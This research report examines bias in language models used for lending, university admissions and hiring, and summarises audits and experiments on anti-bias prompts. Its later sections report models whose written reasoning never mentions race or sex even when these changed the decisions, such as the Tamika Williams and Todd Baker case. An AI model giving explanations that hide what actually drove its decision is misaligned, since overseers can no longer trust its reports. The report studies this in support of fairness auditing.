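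*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 personal loans that a US online lender made in 2019. The lender's software approved and priced the loans without human involvement and didn't use race or sex. The audit compared how profitable the loans were across groups. A lender that prices risk accurately should earn about the same return from each group. A lower return suggests that the group got cheaper loans than its risk justified.

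Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. So Black borrowers and men appear to have paid too little for their level of risk, and women too much. The lender's average profit targets for Black borrowers and men were among its highest, because it wanted a larger return on riskier loans, so it had not deliberately accepted lower returns from them.

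Poor calibration probably explains much of the difference. The lender wouldn't share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built their own from the same data. Their score underestimated Black borrowers' default risk and slightly overestimated women's. The lender's own score seems to have had the same problem, because among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White ones, and women less often than men.

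The researchers could correct the model's calibration by adding race and sex, though US law forbids lenders to do this. With this correction, approval rates would have fallen by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and risen by 1.5 points for women, and average interest rates would have risen by 0.8 points for Black borrowers. The correction barely changed how well the model overall distinguished borrowers who default from those who repay, so a lender that monitored only overall accuracy would probably not notice the bias.

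The audit covers only one lender, and it can't show whether that lender wrongly refused people, because refused applicants have no repayment record. The lender had to estimate borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses. Still, the conventional model undercharged Black borrowers without using race, whereas GPT-4 Turbo, in the mortgage experiments, added a racial surcharge when given the borrower's race.

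*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* associates automated underwriting with smaller racial differences in access to mortgages but slightly larger differences in mortgage costs.

### Why calibrated scores give unequal approval rates

A calibrated score generally can't produce equal approval rates for two groups that repay at different rates. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for a loan. Every applicant has a default risk of either 5% or 20%, the score identifies each person's risk correctly, and the lender approves anyone whose risk is below 10%.

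| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 5% risk | 800 | 500 |
| Applicants with a 20% risk | 200 | 500 |
| Expected defaults if everyone borrowed | 80 (8%) | 125 (12.5%) |
| Approval rate | 80% | 50% |

The lender applies the same rule to everyone, but it approves 80% of group A and only 50% of group B. To approve 80% of group B as well, it would have to lend to 300 people with a 20% risk of default while refusing everyone in group A with the same risk. About 10.6% of its borrowers in group B would then default, compared with 5% in group A. It could instead lower group A's approval rate to 50% by refusing 300 safe applicants.

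The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let *S* be the estimated default risk and *g* the group. If the score is calibrated, its average within a group equals the group's default rate. That average also equals the area under the curve that shows what share of the group scores above each possible cut-off *t*:

$$P(\text{default} \mid g) = E[S \mid g] = \int_0^1 P(S > t \mid g)\,dt$$

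Groups with different default rates must have different approval rates at some cut-offs, because equal approval rates at every cut-off would make the integrals equal, and therefore the default rates too. The approval rates could still match at the cut-off the lender uses.

Calibration alone doesn't make a score fair. Suppose the lender ignores everything it knows about individuals in group B and gives them all the group's average risk of 12.5%. The score is still calibrated, because 12.5% of them would default. But the lender now refuses all 1,000, including the 500 who are as safe as the people it approves in group A. A lender that judges people by the average for their neighbourhood can make the same mistake. So an auditor has to check what information a score leaves out as well as whether it is calibrated.

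Agarwal and colleagues couldn't have tested their models for calibration, because the models gave no probabilities and the applicants never received the loans. A lender could test calibration by having a model estimate the default risk of past loans and comparing those estimates with repayment in each group.

### Chatbots that advise borrowers

Chatbots can influence borrowers before they apply. Experian, a credit bureau, now offers an app inside ChatGPT that shows users personal loan offers from its lending partners, according to Financial IT's *Experian Brings Personal Loan Shopping to ChatGPT With New AI-Powered Experience*. There is very little evidence on whether chatbots advise borrowers differently because of their race or sex, and the closest studies are about financial advice in general.

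The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes a study in which chatbots' financial advice varied with the race and gender of the person in the scenario, and from one chatbot to another. The researchers tested seven chatbots, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Give Inconsistent and Biased Financial Advice, Study Finds* (2026). They said the advice wasn't necessarily incorrect, so a difference between two answers doesn't always mean that one person got worse advice.

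*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) collects 31,734 of GPT-4o's answers to invented people in India who wanted financial advice. The model also had to estimate each person's wealth, income and savings before and after following the advice. Its estimates of how much money people started with were much higher for men than for otherwise identical women. Mahajan puts the difference at 60.1%, though the averages in the paper imply about 48%. The model more often steered women towards cautious saving and men towards investing and starting businesses. It also gave lower estimates for people from disadvantaged castes. These differences in estimated money could affect advice about borrowing, but the study didn't test whether the model recommended different loans.

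A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could describe borrowers with the same finances but different names to a chatbot, then compare the loans it recommends, the interest rates it tells them to expect, and how often it advises them not to apply. Advice not to apply matters most for detecting discrimination, because a borrower who never applies doesn't appear in any lender's records.

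## How do models judge university applicants?

US universities that describe how they use AI in admissions mostly have it score or summarise parts of an application, and they say people make every decision. The best-known of these universities don't seem to have published any evidence on whether their tools treat groups of applicants differently. Models' essay scores can be less accurate for people writing in a second language. In the largest test of whom models would admit, small models strongly favoured poorer applicants.

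### What universities use AI for

Virginia Tech applicants write four short essays. Two people used to score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. For the 2025–26 cycle, a language model developed by the university's own researchers replaced one of the two readers, according to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025). A second person now reads the essay if the model's score and the first reader's differ by more than two points. The university describes the model's role as confirming the human score.

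The main attraction is speed. Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment at Virginia Tech, told Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, that the model would save at least 8,000 hours. A human reader takes about two minutes per essay, so with the previous year's 57,622 applications, removing one reading of each essay would save

$$\frac{57{,}622 \times 4 \times 2}{60} \approx 7{,}700 \text{ hours}$$

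minus the time for extra readings when the scores disagree.

The two-point rule catches large disagreements, but it could often miss a model that consistently scored one group a point too low. The harm would depend on whether Virginia Tech averages the two scores or uses only the human one, which is not clear from its announcements. Because every essay has both a human and a model score, the university could check for this bias by comparing the average difference between the scores across groups of applicants.

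Virginia Tech says that its researchers rigorously tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but it doesn't seem to have published the tests or any evaluation of the first cycle. In October 2026, Virginia Tech announced that it had met its enrolment goals, with 7,495 first-year students from a record 58,052 applications. Those figures don't measure how well the model scored the essays.

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) has used an automatic essay scorer, Project Essay Grade, since 2019, as The Daily Tar Heel reported in *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). The program was trained on scores from the admissions office's strongest evaluators and rates writing quality from one to four. UNC adopted it years before ChatGPT, so findings about today's language models may not apply to it.

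UNC now says on its website that AI programs "provide data points" about applicants' essays and transcripts, and that trained people evaluate every application. Readers can override the essay score, and the university told The Daily Tar Heel that it doesn't use the score to eliminate applicants in a first round. But UNC also said it wanted to free its readers to focus on content. If readers no longer judge the writing themselves, they have little reason to notice a wrong score.

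The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) uses an AI chatbot to interview applicants who submit a research project. Students upload the project, the chatbot questions them about it on video, and faculty members review the recording. Caltech's admissions director told Gecker that the aim is to gauge whether students understand their own research and take joy in it. The tool, VIVA, helped screen roughly 10% of recent early applicants, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Caltech planned to expand its use of AI in 2026. *Viva VIVA!*, published by the tool's maker, InitialView, calls the pilot a success. A fair test would have to check whether faculty see less joy in applicants who are nervous on camera or speak English as a second language.

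Other universities use AI to condense files. North Carolina State University has it summarise key data from applications and transcripts before a person reads the essay, according to ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges*. Stony Brook University has tested summaries of essays and recommendation letters that highlight circumstances such as an illness or a parent's death. Even without a score, a summary can affect a decision if it leaves out something important.

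### One programme that published its method

*Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a real deployment, in a summer research programme for undergraduates at Purdue University rather than an admissions office. The programme first used fixed rules, such as a minimum grade average, to cut about 3,000 applications to 1,200. GPT-5.2 then scored each applicant's statement of purpose from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including initiative and problem solving, and had to support each score with excerpts from the statement. The whole batch took 4.6 hours and cost $25.

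The programme coordinator then went through the applicants in order of total score and chose the strongest. Aggarwal and colleagues call this human review essential, but it took only about four hours. If the coordinator looked at all 1,200 applicants, each got an average of 12 seconds, which is enough time to check a quotation but not to read a statement of at least 450 words. The coordinator also saw the model's score first, and people often follow a recommendation after seeing it.

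The team adjusted the prompt until the model's scores matched the coordinator's on roughly nine sample statements. This doesn't show that the scores would match on other statements, and Aggarwal and colleagues did not formally compare the model's scores with human scores or audit them for fairness. They did compare three OpenAI models, whose total scores differed by about 2 points or less on average for statements that GPT-5.2 scored 13 or more out of 18. For statements it scored below 10, the difference was 4 points or more. The choice of model mattered most for weaker statements, which the coordinator reached last.

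The rubric could also favour some applicants. The team found that the model worked better when the rubric described observable behaviour, such as applying for competitive opportunities, instead of qualities like "contagious enthusiasm". Behaviour is easier to check, but a student with a job or little guidance may have had fewer opportunities to apply for.

### Essay scores and first language

Universities that have a model score essays need to know whether it scores second-language writers as accurately as native speakers. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on this in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*. They used 5,592 essays on six topics, from a collection of more than 25,000 by US school students in grades 6 to 12. In separate sessions, GPT-4o scored each essay from 1 to 6 and guessed the writer's sex and first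 language.

The researchers measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, a common statistic in essay scoring:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here *O*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of essays that people scored *i* and the model scored *j*, and *E*<sub>ij</sub> is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Squaring the difference makes one large disagreement count more than several small ones. GPT-4o reached 0.629, which is moderate agreement.

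When GPT-4o correctly guessed a writer's first language, its average scoring error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. When it guessed wrongly or was unsure, the error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native writers. Yang and colleagues don't make clear whether the larger errors meant lower or higher scores, so GPT-4o scored these students less accurately but didn't necessarily penalize them. They found little difference between male and female students.

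This doesn't prove that recognising a writer as non-native caused the errors. The essays that GPT-4o recognised were probably the ones with the most unusual grammar and phrasing, which any reader may find harder to score. The effect also varied by topic, and was significant in the expected direction for three of the six topics and in the opposite direction for one. Only 561 of the writers were non-native, and two-thirds of them wrote about distance learning.

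GPT-4o was also less accurate at telling native from non-native writers than a rule of always guessing "native" would have been. It was right for an average of 82% of essays across the six topics, compared with about 92% for the rule. It beat the rule only on distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native.

Some of the errors might come from models scoring grammar too harshly. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared five open models with human raters. On essays by English learners, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored grammar about one point lower than the raters did on a 5-point scale. With a short prompt, it scored cohesion, or how well the essay held together, only 0.12 points lower. Human raters may forgive mistakes in a learner's essay when the meaning is clear, and the prompts didn't tell the models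 that the writers were learners.

The same study found that more detailed instructions don't always help. When Llama 3.1 70B gave one overall score, replacing a short prompt with the full rubric raised its agreement with people from 0.53 to 0.60. When it scored six separate qualities in the learners' essays, the full rubric reduced agreement from 0.32 to 0.24. A university that wants separate scores for grammar, organisation and content therefore can't assume that adding its readers' handbook to the prompt will improve them.

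Kucia and colleagues propose estimating a model's average error from a small set of human-scored essays and correcting for it. For the learners' essays, as few as five were often enough to detect the error. But adding a point to every applicant's grammar score wouldn't change their ranking. If a model scores only second-language writers too low, a university has to measure the model's error separately for them and for native speakers.

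Older scoring software isn't necessarily fairer than language models. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, found that language models and a traditional scorer both scored English learners' essays differently from human raters, and the traditional scorer had larger gaps overall.

All of these are school or classroom essays, in which students argue a position or practise English. An admissions essay is usually personal, and the university may care more about what it reveals than about how well it is written.

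### Finding personal qualities in an essay

In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder, the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere tried to measure applicants' personal qualities from their essays. Admissions officers and research assistants read 3,131 short essays about applicants' activities and jobs, and marked whether each showed any of seven qualities, such as leadership or a wish to help others. The researchers trained language models on these judgements, then used the models to score the essays of 309,594 people who had applied to US colleges in 2008 and 2009.

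The models largely agreed with the human readers across demographic groups. Their scores also helped predict who would graduate within six years. CU Boulder's *Should AI read your college essay?* reports that applicants whose essays showed leadership were slightly more likely to graduate, even after the researchers accounted for test scores, demographics and other factors. This is better evidence of validity than most hiring studies have, because it compares the scores with what applicants later did.

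This finding may no longer hold, however, because the applicants wrote their essays long before chatbots could do it for them and didn't know that a program would check for particular qualities. The study's first author told CU Boulder that the program gives the sentence "I donated clothing to a homeless shelter" a 99.8% probability of showing a wish to help others. Anyone who learns this can add such a sentence, even if it isn't true.

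No college was using these tools when the study came out. But Louis Hickman, who co-wrote it, leads the research team behind Virginia Tech's essay-reading model, so the study may be the best published guide to the thinking behind that model. The study can't show how accurate Virginia Tech's model is, because the university trained it on its own essays and scoring rules.

### When the model decides whom to admit

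When a model only scores an essay, the university decides how much weight to give the score. A model that decides on admission also has to weigh grades against activities and family background. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) tested how models do this, using about 5 million prompts and 30,000 invented applicants to 60 real US colleges.

The researchers built the applicant profiles from national statistics, so richer applicants tended to have higher test scores and more activities. Each profile gave a grade average, SAT score, activities, leadership roles and awards, but no essay. It also included four clues to family income: postcode, public or private high school, whether the applicant qualified for an application fee waiver, and whether they were the first generation in their family to go to college. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered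 "admit" or "reject", and the researchers repeated a tenth of the tests with a prompt that also required a short explanation.

The table shows odds ratios before and after the models had to explain their decisions. Odds are the chance of admission divided by the chance of rejection, so an odds ratio of 2 means that a feature doubles the odds. The researchers ranked applicants by academic record and activities, then divided them into fifths. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how many fifths an applicant would have to move up to raise their odds as much as having both a fee waiver and first-generation status would.

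| Model | Fee waiver | First generation | One academic fifth higher | Both clues, in academic fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2.25 → 3.67 | 1.89 → 1.38 | 2.73 → 2.74 | 1.4 → 1.6 |
| Mistral | 2.04 → 1.70 | 5.75 → 3.54 | 2.94 → 1.58 | 2.3 → 3.9 |
| Qwen2 | 1.86 → 2.10 | 10.30 → 7.22 | 2.45 → 2.08 | 3.3 → 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | No result → 2.10 | No result → 3.38 | No result → 1.69 | No result → 3.7 |

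Llama 3.1 has no result for the first test because it rejected nearly everyone until it had to explain its decisions. The other three models clearly favoured both groups. If a model admitted 10% of applicants whose parents went to college, Qwen2's odds ratio of 10.30 would mean admitting about 53% of otherwise similar first-generation applicants, and Gemma 2's ratio of 1.89 would mean admitting about 17%. The other two clues, postcode and type of school, had much weaker effects, with the models slightly favouring applicants from richer postcodes and private schools.

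Nghiem and colleagues conclude that explaining a decision strengthens the preference for poorer applicants, but their odds ratios for first-generation status fell in all three models with results for both tests. The last column helps reconcile the two. For Mistral without explanations, the calculation is

$$\frac{\ln 2.04 + \ln 5.75}{\ln 2.94} \approx 2.3$$

With explanations, Mistral gave less weight to both clues, but it reduced the weight of academic record even more. The combined preference grew relative to academic record in all three models. For Mistral, it reached the equivalent of 3.9 steps in academic record, nearly enough to offset the four steps between the bottom fifth and the top.

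The study didn't compare matched pairs, and it adjusted for academic record only by grouping applicants into fifths. This grouping probably hides some of the preference, because poorer applicants within each fifth would tend to have slightly weaker records. A bigger limitation is that the models were small and date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 would do.

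### A bias or an admissions policy?

A university can have good reasons to favour poorer applicants. For example, a high test score may be stronger evidence of ability when the student had no tutor. Many US colleges practise holistic review, which weighs grades and test scores together with an applicant's personal qualities and circumstances. Holistic review has attracted more attention since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on race in admissions.

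But no university chose the strength of these preferences. Without explanations, first-generation status was worth 0.6 academic fifths to Gemma 2 and 2.6 to Qwen2, so a university that switched from Gemma 2 to Qwen2 would make its preference for first-generation applicants about four times as strong. Small changes to the prompt also affected the strength of preferences. When the researchers stated the college's exact acceptance rate instead of a range, Gemma 2's odds ratio for a fee waiver rose from 2.25 to 4.15.

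The models also sometimes treated a lack of hardship as a fault. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label 60,000 of the models' explanations. About 46% of the explanations for applicants who weren't first-generation counted that against them. A written explanation may not reveal what actually drove a decision, but a student rejected for this stated reason would have good grounds to object. Holistic review lets a university give credit for overcoming hardship without requiring it to mark down strong students who had none.

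A model's preference for applicants who have faced hardship is defensible as a policy only if the university has chosen it. The safest approach is for the university to decide first how much hardship should count, keep fee waivers and first-generation status out of the model's prompt, and have admissions staff add the agreed weight themselves. Otherwise, staff who give extra credit for hardship may count it twice, because the model's score already includes it.

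Removing those two details won't remove every clue, since applicants often write about their families and jobs. A university could test for this with a paired audit of its own past applications. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes how to do this for gender, by making male, female and gender-neutral versions of past applicants' essays, résumés and recommendation letters. Family income would be harder to change, because it's hard to rewrite an essay about supporting a family through a parent's unemployment for a rich applicant without changing its subject.

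## Does telling the model not to discriminate work?

Telling models not to discriminate removed most of the measured bias in early tests, which used short descriptions of people, but it has been unreliable in later ones. In tests with real résumés and details about the employer, large gaps remained, and the instruction made some small models reject or accept nearly everyone.

### The case for a simple instruction

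Much of the later work builds on *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, in which Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0 for its developer, Anthropic. They had a language model write 70 kinds of decision question in areas such as hiring and credit. Each question described a person in about a paragraph, and the researchers varied the person's age, race and sex.

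They recorded the probability that the model gave to "yes", which can reveal a preference too weak to change the answer. If *p*<sub>g</sub> is that probability for one group and *p*<sub>0</sub> the probability for a baseline group (60-year-old White men), the discrimination score is the difference in log odds, averaged over the questions:

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{p_g}{1-p_g} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

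A score of zero means equal treatment, and a positive score means the model favours the group. Without an anti-bias prompt, Claude 2.0 discriminated both for and against disadvantaged groups in some settings.

The researchers then added sentences telling the model, for example, that discrimination is illegal or that it was "really" important for demographics not to influence the decision. The best of these prompts cut the score to about 0.15. If someone in the baseline group has a 50% chance of a "yes", that score gives a member of the favoured group a chance of

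$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.15}} \approx 53.7\%$$

and the gap is smaller at any other starting point. The new decisions also had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones, so Claude hadn't become fairer by giving everyone the same answer.

A paragraph about a person is much simpler than a job application, though, and Anthropic did not endorse using models to make such decisions automatically. Karvonen and Marks cite another 2023 study as evidence that prompting also worked with real résumés. But Gao and colleagues say that study found no detectable bias by race or sex, so there may have been little bias for an instruction to remove.

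### When the instruction changes everyone's chances

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) got much worse results from similar wording. They tested two very small models on invented applicants for 40 jobs and 20 universities. Each job applicant's profile contained only a name, years of experience, a degree and the number of referrals.

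Their bias score compares the decisions on one profile under a White, a Black, a Latino and an Asian name. It is the standard deviation of the four decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no), multiplied by 100 and averaged over all profiles. A model that ignores names scores 0, and one that always accepts two of the four names scores 50. The table shows the hiring results, with changes in the acceptance rate in percentage points.

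| Sentence added to the prompt | Gemma 2B: bias score | Gemma 2B: change in acceptance | Llama 3.2 3B: bias score | Llama 3.2 3B: change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.55 | – | 26.79 | – |
| Do not discriminate | 20.34 | −20 | 1.79 | +30 |
| Do not discriminate, it is illegal and unethical | 20.63 | −36 | 1.30 | +30 |
| It is very important that demographics have no influence | 0 | −64 | 0.60 | +30 |
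| We do not support affirmative action | 0 | −64 | 0.65 | +30 |

The first two instructions raised Gemma's bias score by 137% and 141%. A profile scores 50 if the decisions for its four names split evenly, and 43.3 if one name gets a different decision from the other three. An increase from 8.55 to 20.34 therefore means that the share of profiles for which the name affected the decision rose from 17–20% to 41–47%.

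The score counts any disagreement between the names, whichever group gains. Some of the increase could therefore come from Gemma responding less consistently to individual names rather than favoring one race more strongly. The last two instructions gave Gemma a perfect score only because it rejected everyone, while Llama's scores improved because it accepted nearly everyone. An auditor who looked only at the bias score would therefore have recommended a system that was useless for choosing between applicants.

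An employer is unlikely to use models this small. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo tested larger ones, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). The work comes from a 2024 thesis, and all the models are old. The researchers gave the models 120 real résumés with names or pronouns that signalled sex. Without an anti-bias prompt, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé.

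The researchers tried telling the model to uphold the company's "values of diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating everyone fairly, and separately tried asking it for reasons. Neither approach consistently reduced the bias, and with one of the prompts, Llama 2 13B was up to three times as likely to hire women as men. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, which could matter more to applicants than the original bias.

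Their measure of bias is 1 minus a p-value, which is a serious weakness. A p-value of 0.01 gives a bias of 0.99, and one of 10<sup>−87</sup> gives a bias of almost exactly 1, so a prompt could greatly shrink a large gap while barely improving the score. The p-values still show that the diversity sentence could backfire. When pronouns signalled sex, GPT-3.5's hiring decisions did not differ significantly between groups under the original prompt (p = 0.26), but they did once the sentence was added (p of about 10<sup>−87</sup>).

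### Adding the employer to the prompt

For *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks tested whether anti-bias prompts still work when the input looks more like an employer's. They used real information technology résumés, with names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman, and included one of four instructions every time:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
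- a strong warning, adapted from Anthropic's study, against favouring or penalising disadvantaged groups
- advice to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary job requirements
- a long statement on fairness, which says that favouring a group only replaces one bias with another

The gaps were small with a simple prompt. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows the racial gaps, in percentage points in favour of Black candidates, when models answered only yes or no. The first column of figures gives the average gap across the four instructions, and the others give the gap for each instruction when the prompt included details about Meta.

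| Model | Simple prompt | Meta, legal reminder | Meta, strong warning | Meta, hidden assumptions | Meta, long statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
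| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

The gap with Meta's details, averaged over the four instructions, reached nearly 12 points for Mistral Small. The models also favoured women, usually by less. The researchers retested the three commercial models without the passages in Meta's culture text that praise varied backgrounds, since these might have encouraged the preferences. The gaps stayed about the same size.

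Having the models write a sentence or two of reasoning first reduced the average racial gap to about zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.9 for GPT-4o. When the researchers then told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, the gaps grew to 7.4, 7.8 and 4.6 points respectively, again in favour of Black candidates. Even GPT-4o's gap, the smallest of the three, can be large relative to its acceptance rates. With the advice about hidden assumptions, it accepted 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White ones, an impact ratio of 0.5.

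Some of the difference between simple and realistic prompts comes from how many people the models accepted. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt, which probably left few borderline cases, and only 40% with Meta's details. But acceptance rates can't explain all of the difference, because GPT-4o rejected a quarter of candidates with the simple prompt and still had a gap of only about 1 point.

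Every prompt in the experiment also contained an anti-bias instruction, so we can't tell how large the gaps would have been without one. The instructions may have reduced a larger preference, had no effect, or helped to cause the preference by drawing attention to race. Karvonen and Marks show that the instructions didn't ensure equal treatment, which is enough reason not to rely on them, but their results don't show that removing them would be harmless. Most of their prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, which made them less realistic.

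### Why might an instruction fail?

An instruction that works in one prompt may not work in another, because a model's answer depends on the whole input. Adding a page of company values to the prompt, for example, can change how much effect the instruction has. In the table above, each of the four instructions produced the smallest gap for at least one model. Some of those differences are probably chance, but an employer could hardly have predicted the best wording for its model. In the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues, the instruction that more than halved one model's gap slightly increased another's.

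Describing the model as a fair-minded professional is no more dependable. In a salary experiment, Keita and colleagues gave five models the role of a senior HR expert who had received ethics or fairness training and used standardised methods. All five still estimated higher salaries for men. Compared with an ordinary recruiter role, the expert role increased the gap for some models and reduced it for others.

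The instruction may also be ambiguous. "Do not discriminate" could mean ignoring race entirely or making allowances for applicants who have faced discrimination. The sentence in the study by Gerszberg and colleagues mentions both diversity and unbiased evaluation, so a model could take it as a reason to favour an underrepresented group. The advice about hidden assumptions is closer to the idea of disparate impact, since it is about questioning requirements that exclude some groups more than others.

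Spelling out what equal treatment meant made little difference in this experiment, which suggests that ambiguity was not the main problem. The strong warning and the long statement both rule out favouring disadvantaged groups. Across the seven models in the table, the average gap was 6.4 points with the strong warning and 8.5 with the long statement, compared with 7.7 with the legal reminder and 7.0 with the advice about hidden assumptions.

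Finally, a model told to ignore race may still respond to proxies for it, such as an applicant's college or language. Proxies can't be the whole explanation, because the instructions also failed when a name signalled race directly. But they do limit how much removing names, the obvious alternative to an instruction, can help.

### Why deleting names is not enough

Karvonen and Marks tested this with anonymised résumés, adding one line that named the candidate as an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or one where most students are not Black (Georgetown or Emory). Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta, so location shouldn't differ much between the groups.

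When the prompt included details about Meta and an anti-bias instruction, all four open models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The average gap was 7.6 points for both Mistral Small and Gemma 3 12B, 2.6 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.3 for Gemma 2 27B. The line naming the college had about as much effect as a name and pronouns in Gemma 2 27B, and about two-thirds to three-quarters as much in the other three models.

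A college also signals prestige and fields of study, so the models might have been reacting to something other than race. The best evidence against this is that the gaps shrank when the researchers edited information about race out of the models' activations.

Personal interests can reveal even more. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, a study set in Singapore, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or White men or women. They asked models to identify each candidate's ethnicity and sex. The models' F1 scores, where 1 means no mistakes, ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for sex.

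Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity. Gemini 3 Flash identified it almost as well without the activities, volunteering and hobbies. An employer could also delete languages, but it would lose information that matters for some jobs, and other details, such as volunteering at a mosque, might still reveal ethnicity.

The 18 models tended to favour résumés with details associated with Chinese and White men, although the qualifications were identical. In most recent US tests, models have instead preferred women and Black candidates. However, the researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, and many real résumés would be harder to classify.

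The wording of a résumé can also signal the applicant's sex. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) analysed German résumés written by language models. After anonymising the résumés and making their language gender-neutral, the researchers could still predict the candidate's sex from words such as *Fachkraft* (skilled worker), but they could predict ethnicity only weakly. Applicants who have a model write their résumé may therefore reveal their sex through words that neither they nor the employer would notice.

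Deleting names is still worthwhile when the name itself causes the problem, as in the Japanese audit by Hoffstedde and colleagues, but it made little difference to selection rates in the Texas teaching audit.

### Does the written reasoning reveal the bias?

An employer may not be able to tell from a model's written reasoning whether it followed an anti-bias prompt. Karvonen and Marks used a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o to look for mentions of race or sex in the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, under prompts that had produced significant gaps. Neither method found a case in which a model mentioned race or sex as part of its justification.

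In another test, Claude Sonnet 4, a model trained to reason at length before answering, accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White and male ones. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, but the model never acknowledged either in its reasoning.

In one case, Claude read the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker, with matching pronouns. Both times it listed the same strengths (about 20 years of experience, an engineering degree and leadership) and the same concerns (a military or government background and poor formatting). It accepted Williams because her skills were transferable, and rejected Baker partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect bias. Some of the 63 changes may have been random,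 so one pair proves little. But randomness can't explain why the changes favoured Black and female candidates overall.

This method only finds biases that a researcher thinks to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for others. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each group.
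2. A language model reads these 30 applications and suggests details that might influence a decision. It doesn't see any of the tested model's answers.
3. For each suggestion, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that emphasises the detail and one that removes it. Another check discards suggestions whose two versions differ in other ways.
4. The tested model decides on both versions and explains its decisions. The researchers use McNemar's test to check whether the changed decisions favour one version, with a stricter threshold because they test many details.
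5. Another model reads the explanations wherever the decision changed. If more than 30% cite the detail as a reason, the researchers drop it, because the model has disclosed its influence.

Arcuschin and colleagues searched seven models for details that affect decisions but rarely or never appear in the models' stated reasons, using 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. In hiring, five of the models had an unmentioned preference for women and five had one for Black candidates, mostly of 3 to 5 percentage points. Preferences for women and minority applicants also appeared in loans and admissions. The racial preference in loans is the opposite of the gap that Bowen and colleagues measured in GPT-4 Turbo.

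The search also found influences that an ordinary audit would probably miss. QwQ-32B was 4.0 points more likely to accept candidates who spoke Spanish, though the job didn't require it. Two Gemma models approved loans 3.3 and 4.4 points more often when the application was in formal language. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

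One race-related detail appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. In loan decisions, Grok's responses sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Neither calling the background irrelevant nor leaving it out of a response proves that it had no effect.

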